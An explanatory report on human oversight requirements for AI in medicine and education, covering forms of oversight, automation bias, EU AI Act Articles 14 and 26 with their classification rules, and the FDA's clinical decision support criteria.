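# Human oversight requirements for AI in health care, education and general-purpose use

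## What human oversight means in rules about AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop an AI system. Legislators, regulators and professional bodies require it most often where a wrong output could injure someone or cause them to lose an opportunity, and their requirements vary widely. A doctor who reads a diagnosis suggested by AI has medical training, a patient she can examine and a licence she could lose. A teacher who checks an essay mark given by AI knows the subject and perhaps the pupil, but may have many more essays to check. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain or an essay due tomorrow must check the answer alone, without already knowing what it should be.

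Official and academic definitions of human oversight fit doctors and teachers better than people who use a chatbot at home. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that somebody has to assign the role, train the person who fills it and give them a place in an organisation. A chatbot user meets almost none of these conditions. Yet Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that chatbot companies warn of mistakes and recommend that people check important information, which makes the user the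 overseer as well.

### Four forms of oversight

In case-by-case review, a person approves or rejects each AI output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist might have to sign every report that an AI system drafts.

In retrospective review, a person checks AI decisions after they have taken effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, tutors read the logs of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers, which the students had already seen. Social media companies do something similar on a far larger scale. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can take a post down automatically and involve qualified staff only afterwards, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025).

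In sampled review, a person checks only a share of the decisions, before or after they take effect. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a defined sampling rate and gives 10% of the decision logs as an example. In monitoring, a person watches the system's overall performance and can intervene, but does not check individual outputs. For example, a hospital safety officer might track whether a scan-reading tool is getting worse over the months.

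People who write about AI more often speak of a "human in the loop" or a "human on the loop". Both phrases were long used in the debate over autonomous weapons, and the European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines brought them into AI policy. Writers have used them loosely since. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the most useful way to distinguish them, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process continues but the person could have prevented or changed the result, they are on the loop and work as a switch. Suppose software drafts a referral letter. The doctor is in the loop if the letter waits for her signature, and on the loop if it goes out in ten minutes unless she objects, though her screen may look much the same in both cases.

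Case-by-case review puts a person in the loop. Monitoring and retrospective review put a person on the loop and let the system make autonomous decisions, which take effect without a person approving each case. A retrospective reviewer may be able to reverse such a decision but cannot prevent it. Sampled review is a hybrid when it takes place in advance, because the sampled cases are held until a reviewer approves them and the rest are decided autonomously.

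Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who have the preparation and the capacity to intervene. On their account, someone who must click "approve" on every output, and does so without judgement, is part of the process rather than its overseer. That seems right, but their definition is narrower than the legislation they discuss. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is headed "Human oversight", includes a gate. With some exceptions, users of certain biometric systems may not act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

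*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the trade-offs of each position. Having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest option, and reviewers start approving decisions without checking them when volume rises. On-the-loop supervision saves time but depends on people staying alert, which becomes harder over time. Reviewing aggregate figures works for any number of decisions, but reviewers notice harm to an individual late. A sensible deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital or school) will combine these approaches according to the stakes, monitoring everything and reviewing case by case the decisions that could do the most damage.

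### Five questions about any arrangement

The bare phrase "human in the loop" leaves most of this open, and that can be convenient. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, coin their title by analogy with greenwashing, for the habit of mentioning a human so that a system sounds safe. They would rather know who is involved, where that person sits in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. Wagner and colleagues (2025) also ask how much time people get and what liability attaches to their decisions. Put together, these come down to five questions:

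1. Who oversees the system?
2. At what moment do they act?
3. What information do they have?
4. What power do they have to change the outcome?
5. Who answers for mistakes?

Several people often share oversight of an AI tool. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan together with the tool's flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. Only the clinician who reads a scan is well placed to help that patient, but perhaps only the safety officer could notice that the tool has started to miss bleeds in one group of patients.

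A check made before an output takes effect can prevent the harm, which is why the EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind. The order of steps within the check also matters. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which finds that people agree with a system more readily when they see its answer before forming their own. A teacher who reads an essay before seeing the AI's mark is therefore performing a different check from one who sees the mark first.

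Information is of little use to people who lack the time or knowledge to act on it. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes gave unsafe or incorrect advice. According to the EDPS, its providers (the organisations that developed it and put it on the market) assumed that oncologists would catch the errors. Many of those doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge a recommendation, or did not understand the system well enough to do so.

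Overseers' formal authority can also be hard to use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training. The EDPS reports that some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices, staff could have stopped bad notices, but their managers set targets for volume and many notices went out without proper review. The EDPS therefore includes the overseer's intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, along with the means to intervene, the relevant information and the authority to override.

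Responsibility for a decision should rest with whoever has the power to make it. A doctor who has the information, the time and the final say can fairly be held responsible, and makers of clinical decision support (software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care) usually describe doctors as being in this position. By contrast, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame despite having no real ability to affect the outcome. The paper adds that US judges regularly attribute liability for accidents involving robots to the human nearby rather than to the people who designed or deployed the machine. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, raises a similar but milder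 concern that a clinician can remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made.

### What oversight is for

Legislators seldom say why they want a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, identify nine roles that this person might play, including some that few people would admit to, such as protecting the human's job or showing that the regulator has done something.

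People usually justify human oversight as a way to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that accused claimants of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. If the two groups of cases were comparable, human review more than halved the error rate but still let through many false accusations.

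A second purpose is to protect rights and dignity, which depends only partly on accuracy. On this view, a decision about someone's liberty or livelihood should come from a person who can listen to their side and give reasons they can contest. A judge might be worth keeping even if a sentencing algorithm predicted reoffending better. The argument is more persuasive when it rests on what the person does, such as hearing an objection or noticing an unusual circumstance. Sceptics will find it hard to accept the stronger claim that a human presence in itself makes a decision humane.

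Accountability is a third purpose: a named person must answer for the result, legally or morally.

The last purpose is to preserve human skill. It is not one of the nine roles, though job protection comes closest. It affects all the other purposes, because an overseer who has lost the skill cannot catch errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less ready when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, have the same effect on the people who supervise them. The EDPS checklist includes the modest countermeasure of periodically testing operators on decisions they make without the system. The concern is more direct in schools, because they exist to build pupils' skills.

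An arrangement that serves one of these purposes can fail another, because each requires different powers. Crootof and colleagues note that a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while a person who is there to justify a decision needs insight into it but no power to alter it. A liability sponge needs only to be present. A pupil's right to appeal an AI mark to a human examiner gives that pupil a hearing, but does nothing for classmates with wrong marks who never complain. Monitoring might reveal that the system undermarks a whole group of pupils, but it gives none of them a hearing. A doctor who corrects AI drafts all day may catch most of the errors but slowly lose the ability to write notes unaided.

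### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a clinician might treat a nonexistent bleed that the software flagged, or miss a real one that it did not. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both kinds of error where decision aids were imperfect. It also found that complacency, a related problem that arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as novices and does not go away with simple practice.

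Errors of omission are the harder of the two to design against. A reviewer who approves a queue of alerts sees only the cases the system flagged, not the ones it missed. Sampling can help if the sample comes from everything the system handled, and the EDPS checklist calls for samples with both positive and negative outcomes. Researchers have tested the effect on doctors and teachers by planting mistakes and measuring the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a human reviewer notices and corrects.

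The bias also has legal consequences. EU data protection law places special limits on decisions "based solely on automated processing", and an organisation could try to escape them by adding a human reviewer. The EDPS regards this as a mistake, since the decision is still in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. In Durham, England, a tool introduced in 2017 scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Police officers kept the final say, but in practice they frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

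### How binding a requirement is

A requirement to oversee AI may come from a statute, a regulator's guidance, a professional duty or a contract, and its force depends on the source. A statute, or a regulation with the force of one, binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can penalise a breach. Such rules can be very specific. According to Crootof and colleagues, US railway regulations require the designers of automatic train controls to keep the operator "in the loop" for at least thirty minutes at a time and to use no more than seven colours in displays.

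AI legislation is mostly vague about what human oversight means. The EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, the category subject to its strictest requirements short of a ban. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that a stop button exists and that staff were trained. Finding out whether those staff notice wrong outputs requires an experiment, which costs far more and may produce results that don't apply to other hospitals.

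Regulators use guidance to explain how they interpret wording that legislators left open. In UK data protection law, as the law firm Wiggin summarises it, a decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". Parliament did not specify how much involvement is enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, addresses this in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance updated in March. Departing from guidance does not in itself break the law, but an organisation that does so may have to persuade the regulator that it met the statute another way. Some guidance carries even less weight. The EDPS, for example, offers its checklist for self-assessment and says it is not a formal test of compliance.

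Professional duties fall on the individual. Doctors, and in many places teachers, answer to a body that can restrict or withdraw their right to practise, and an injured patient can also sue. These duties apply whatever software the employer buys, even if no AI statute covers it or the doctor had no say in the purchase.

Gaube and colleagues treat the enforcement of contractual obligations as part of one layer of oversight, but a contract generally binds only the parties who made it. A school's contract can require its supplier to hand over logs or switch off a feature on request, but the pupils usually have no legal right to enforce those terms. For someone using a chatbot at home, the contract is the provider's terms of service, and the company that supplies the answers is also the one advising the user to check them.

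## The EU AI Act: one oversight rule for medical and educational systems

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026, applies the same oversight rule to a hospital's scan-reading software and a university's admissions software. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, imposes transparency duties on some others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. General-purpose models have a separate chapter. The oversight rule, Article 14, applies to high-risk systems. Legislators wrote it to cover credit scoring and border control as well as medicine, so it names no profession and doesn't specify what a radiologist, for example, has to do. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

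### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A company therefore cannot sell an opaque system and leave the hospital to work out how to supervise it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* does not define "effectively", and much of the argument about the article comes from that omission.

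Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. The paragraph covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, if a provider sells software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue, a short-staffed hospital might start to treat unflagged scans as clear. The provider should anticipate this when it designs the oversight measures.

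Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the product, for example with a screen that hides the AI's mark until the examiner has entered her own. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain scans. This proportionality lets one article cover very different systems, but it leaves open whether a person in a hospital or school should approve each output, check a sample or watch overall performance.

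A non-binding guideline from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), is firmer. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate every action before it takes effect, even when there are many of them. It discourages retrospective review because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. In one example, a smart insulin pump holds each proposed dose until a doctor has validated or adjusted it. This is workable for that pump, which the patient refills after the doctor's decision, but it would defeat the purpose of a pump that adjusts insulin every few minutes through the night.

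Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that they can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

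The clause on automation bias requires awareness of the tendency but not protection against it. A doctor who knows that people rely too much on software can still do so at the end of a long shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is the right target. They also criticise the uneven split of responsibility, since the duty falls on providers although deployers largely control the working conditions that encourage over-reliance.

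The two-person check in paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. It does not cover software that only confirms a person is who they claim to be. A school could still come under the rule unintentionally. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives the example of a system that monitors corridors and canteens for bullying, which might qualify as remote biometric identification. Two people would then have to confirm a match before the school acted on it, although a single person could reject a university applicant based on an AI score.

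### What the deployer must add

Article 26 covers the deployer, here the hospital or university that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

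The Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides might not have had the "authority" that the article requires. "Support" presumably includes enough time to do the job, but the article sets no maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could therefore train a radiologist very well and still assign her twice as many scans as she can read carefully.

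The 2026 amendments weakened the Act's AI literacy duty. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but need not guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level. The amendments did not change the Article 26 duty to assign competent overseers, so Article 26 is the stricter of the two provisions for any hospital or school with a high-risk system.

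### How educational systems become high-risk

Educational systems are classed as high-risk through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The third point of the amended list, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, covers four educational uses: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone will receive or can access, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

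Whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, so similar software can be classified differently. A language app that students choose for themselves, and that leads to no certificate, is not on the list. A learning assistant is on the list if teachers use its end-of-unit reports to help decide year-end grades. Although a plagiarism checker for homework could wrongly accuse a student, the Commission also leaves it off the list because the fourth use covers only tests.

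Article 6(3) then releases some systems that are on the list but pose no significant risk of harm. A provider can rely on it if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as averaging a pupil's grades with fixed weights;
- improves the result of work a person has already completed, such as an exam paper that a teacher wants to check for ambiguous questions;
- detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, as when software flags a marker who has suddenly become harsher;
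- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating and indexing application documents.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so these exemptions don't apply to it. Profiling broadly means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance or behaviour. The provider makes the initial judgement about whether a system is exempt, and must document that judgement before the product goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the documentation.

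One of the Commission's examples shows how broadly the exemption can be read. A human proctor who suspects a student of cheating in an online test asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion, and the system reports that the student's keystrokes and mouse movements are consistent with cheating. The Commission considers this exempt because the system improves a completed human activity. But the proctor has not yet decided whether the student cheated, and people too readily accept output that agrees with them. The example is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that software profiles pupils when it assigns them to schools by home address and sibling attendance, since analysing how a student types during an exam looks at least as much like profiling.

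### The ban on emotion recognition

The Act bans some educational uses of AI even with human oversight. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school may not use software that labels pupils as bored or anxious from their faces, even if a teacher reviews every label. Exam-monitoring software may look for glances away from the screen, but a version that inferred nervousness would probably be banned.

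Systems allowed under the medical exception still require human oversight, because Annex III lists emotion recognition as high-risk wherever the law permits it. A therapist who used such a tool with an autistic pupil would therefore need the abilities in paragraph 4. The boundary of the ban is uncertain. Langer and colleagues point out that the law lets systems infer physical states such as fatigue but not emotions such as sadness, and ask what happens when the fatigue is a symptom of depression. A school that bought a tool to spot tired pupils might not know whether it was detecting a physical state or an emotion.

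### How medical devices become high-risk

Medical software is mostly classed as high-risk through product law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under EU legislation listed in Annex I and needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The list includes the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Under the MDR, manufacturers can certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, but software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs outside assessment, so most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

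The exemptions for minor and preparatory tasks do not apply to these manufacturers, since Article 6(3) covers only systems on the Annex III list. That list also includes some medical systems, such as those for triaging emergency patients and for deciding whether someone is eligible for public health care. A tool that reorders a radiologist's reading list is probably not a patient triage system in this sense, but this would be less clear if a hospital used the tool's flags to decide which patients the emergency doctor sees first.

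Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* notes that the MDR has rules on safety and clinical evidence but does not require human oversight. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to take AI medical devices largely out of the Act's direct requirements, and the law firm found it unclear whether any oversight duty would have remained. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position with a similar effect. According to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, Parliament wanted assessment under the existing device legislation to become the main route, with only the relevant parts of the Act applying directly.

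Manufacturers reasonably complained that two overlapping laws can mean two sets of paperwork for the same device. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes the industry association's campaign for a single pathway through the device regulations. The campaign failed. The political agreement of 7 May 2026 left out the December proposal and kept medical devices under the Act's high-risk requirements, although it exempted machinery.

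Devices received a smaller concession. The Commission can use implementing acts to limit the Act's application where sectoral legislation contains equivalent AI requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to clarify these rules. The concession seems to offer little for oversight, because the MDR has no equivalent to Article 14. Legislators would first have to add an oversight clause to the device rules.

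### Dates, standards and guidance

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems, including the educational ones, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028.

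According to Orrick, an Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified, and this deadline may apply to systems at many state universities. Providers of admissions software therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid substantial changes, though few AI products stay unchanged for long.

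Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies translate the Act's requirements into specifications. Once the Commission has cited these standards in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system complies if its provider follows them, unless the authorities can prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

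The German standards institute, DIN, published a draft of the standard on human oversight on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes three categories of measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these is the case-by-case approval that AESIA recommends. Another heading covers situations in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which may help the makers of fast-acting insulin pumps. DIN describes the document as "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to contain different guidance for radiologists and admissions officers.

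Official guidance is also unfinished. Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk, but the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and held a consultation until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. That version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It will also cover only classification. The volume on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to later guidelines.

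### An admissions ranker and a scan-triage tool

Software that ranks university applicants and a tool that moves head scans with suspected bleeding to the top of a radiologist's list are both high-risk systems. The providers of both must give overseers the five abilities listed in paragraph 4.

To understand the tool's limits, the radiologist needs to know which kinds of bleed it tends to miss, how patient movement affects it, and whether the provider tested it on children. She may notice an anomaly within one shift, for instance if the number of flags doubles after a scanner update. The admissions officer has a more basic need to find out what the score represents. If the provider trained the software on past offers, a high score means that earlier committees would have liked the applicant, not that the applicant will do well. Faults may show up only when someone compares a whole year's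 offers with those of previous years, which an officer reading individual files is badly placed to do.

Awareness of automation bias helps the radiologist more than it helps the admissions officer. The radiologist's main risk is an error of omission, because an unflagged scan arrives late in her list and she half expects to find nothing on it. She still reads the scan, so a warning might make her look harder. Admissions staff who start at the top of the ranking and stop when the places are full will never open the file of the applicant in 6,000th place, so awareness cannot protect that applicant. The university would have to read a sample of files from the lower ranks, which Article 14 does not expressly require.

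Overseers can interpret an output more easily when they have something to check it against. If the tool highlights a region of a scan, the radiologist can look at it and judge whether it shows blood. An admissions officer has nothing similar to check when one applicant scores 71 and another scores 69. AESIA suggests counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result. The officer might learn that another year of mathematics would have raised an applicant by 800 places. This shows how much mathematics affects the ranking, but the university has to decide whether it should matter that much.

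The radiologist can easily override the tool, because she writes her own report whatever it has flagged. But she cannot reverse a delay. If a bleed waited three hours at the bottom of the list, her correct diagnosis may come too late. The university can reverse any ranking until it sends out offers, but it has a fixed number of places, so every applicant an officer moves up may push another out. Without agreed grounds for an override, officers' discretion could add new unfairness.

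Stopping the triage tool should return the list to its old order within seconds, and the hospital needs enough staff at night to manage without it. If the university stopped the ranker halfway through the year, the software would have ranked some applicants and a person would have to assess the rest. A "safe state" for admissions is more likely to mean freezing all offers and starting again. The stop button costs almost nothing, but the university would also need people who could read 12,000 files at short notice.

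Deployers' duties also differ. A radiologist's qualifications provide most of the competence that Article 26 requires, but admissions officers have no equivalent licence, so the university has to decide what competence means. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. Applicants therefore have a right to know that the university is using the system on them, but Article 26 gives patients no such right when a tool is covered through device law. Certain deployers of Annex III systems, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The university will have to complete the template, but the hospital won't,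 at least for this tool.

### Checklist or measurement

A checklist audit would not prove that either institution's oversight is effective. A radiologist who accepts every flag the tool produces could still pass, because she has been trained and has a stop button. Langer and colleagues envisage an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period, recording whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. The test has to include accuracy because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every bad output and still be useless.

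The wording of Article 14 supports both approaches. Paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and it is hard to know whether they can without watching them try. Paragraph 4, however, requires providers to enable certain abilities, and a provider can enable a doctor to override an output without ensuring that she does so at the right moment. There are also practical reasons to prefer the checklist. Measurement costs money, and it is unclear how often to repeat it, since a test result might stop being valid whenever the provider updates the software or the hospital changes its staff. Langer and colleagues worry that small firms without a compliance department may put off using AI if they cannot tell what the law requires.

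AESIA's guideline recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes to measure how well staff catch them. Deployers would switch it on before launch and during training, then analyse how staff respond. In the insulin example, the system proposes an inappropriate dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. The agency confines this mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. This restriction is understandable, but it probably makes staff seem better at catching errors than they are. People look harder when they know they are being tested, and the exercise contains far more mistakes than an ordinary week. Airport security services deal with the same problem by inserting fake weapons into live X-ray images and telling the screener immediately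 afterwards. A hospital could do the same only if it were certain of removing each planted error before it reached a patient.

The method also suits medicine better than admissions. A later scan or an expert panel can usually establish whether a patient was bleeding, so a hospital can count its radiologists' misses. A university can plant a misread transcript and see who spots it, but it cannot so easily plant an unfair ranking because, as Langer and colleagues note, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A catch rate for admissions officers would therefore mostly measure how well they spot clerical errors, while the more serious complaint against admissions software is that it may rank whole groups of applicants too low.

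Langer and colleagues suggest that auditors start with a checklist and run an experiment if the results are not clear enough. But a checklist gives its clearest results when every box is ticked, which can happen even where oversight exists only on paper. It would be better to require an experiment wherever a missed error could kill someone or deprive them of their education, whatever the checklist shows.

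The oversight standard may settle much of this in practice, since most providers will want the presumption of conformity it brings. DIN's contents list has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and for testing for it, which suggests that the drafters distinguish between the two. But the standard is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and even a demanding test at the provider's premises would not reveal that a hospital has given its radiologist too many scans to read.

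## US medical software: the FDA's test of independent review by a clinician

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of most diagnostic software. In US law, oversight can instead exempt software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act narrowed that definition to exclude some kinds of clinical decision support. Software may qualify for the exclusion if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A provider whose product meets the conditions can sell it without going to the FDA first.

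### The four criteria

The exclusion has four criteria, and software must meet all of them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets each one. The provider must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a device that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
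2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

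Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's input data. A tool that looks for bleeding in head scans fails Criterion 1 because it analyses images, so it is a device even if a radiologist carefully reads every scan. Software that works from the radiologist's written report can meet both criteria. One blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and does not specify how many readings make a pattern.

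This is a slightly odd way to exempt software whose output clinicians can check, since a radiologist can check a highlighted patch of a scan more directly than a ranking drawn from dozens of studies. But the FDA had regulated image analysis for many years before 2016, and Congress did not change that.

### Criterion 3: recommendations to a professional

The FDA interprets Criterion 3 as covering software that informs or influences a clinician's decision but does not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. Software can meet the criterion if it lists treatment options, even in ranked order, warns about drug interactions or gives reminders about screening. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment instruction does not meet it, although the FDA now chooses not to enforce the criterion in some of these cases.

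"Health professional" here covers anyone whom a state or other governing body licenses, registers or certifies to provide health care, including nurses, pharmacists and social workers. It does not cover patients or their caregivers, so software that gives them recommendations remains a device. One of the FDA's examples is a calculator that suggests an insulin dose to a person with diabetes based on their meal, blood sugar and planned exercise. The distinction makes sense because most patients lack the training to review the basis for a dose.

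However, not every device faces FDA review. Under separate policies, the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software it considers low-risk. The law firm Covington notes that the January guidance contained nothing new about symptom checkers or health chatbots, which left their providers unsure of their regulatory status.

### Criterion 4: what the clinician should see

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

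- the intended use, including which professionals and patients it is for;
- the inputs it requires, how staff should obtain them and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that she can judge whether it suits her patients;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

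A provider can take another approach if it still enables independent review.

Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether software is regulated as a device. One tool ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings, so it meets Criterion 4. Another tool ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but omits this information, so it is a device. Its provider could take it out of device regulation by adding the information, without changing its recommendations.

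The FDA does not consider software intended for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it displays all its inputs and links to the supporting studies.

### One risk score, two time horizons

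The guidance gives two examples of software that differ only in how far ahead they predict. Both use a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. The first predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events, and the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it. The second predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, and the FDA will regulate it as a device.

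According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), slides from an FDA webinar in March, the long-term version fails only Criterion 3 and the 24-hour version fails Criterion 4. The FDA excuses the first failure here but not the second.

If the software predicts that a patient has a high long-term risk, the doctor can repeat the blood pressure reading, look up how the provider validated the score and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If it predicts a heart attack tonight, she has to decide whether to send him to hospital now. She could still read the validation study, but the delay might harm him. The inputs are equally familiar in both cases, so the FDA's distinction depends entirely on whether she has time to use them to check the prediction.

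The rule for predictions between those horizons is less clear because, as Covington points out, the FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. The agency is lenient towards software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. One of its time-critical examples is a tool that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care, but the example gives no deadline. The provider of a 14-day prediction would have to guess whether it counts as time-critical.

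### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA published the previous version of this guidance in September 2022, replaced it on 6 January 2026, and reissued the new text on 29 January with a small correction. The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, such software failed Criterion 3, as did any risk score for a specific disease, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*. The FDA would therefore have meant to regulate the long-term cardiovascular score as a device.

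Software that gives a single recommendation still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements. One example is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past prescriptions. Because the statute has not changed, the FDA could later withdraw this policy without an act of Congress.

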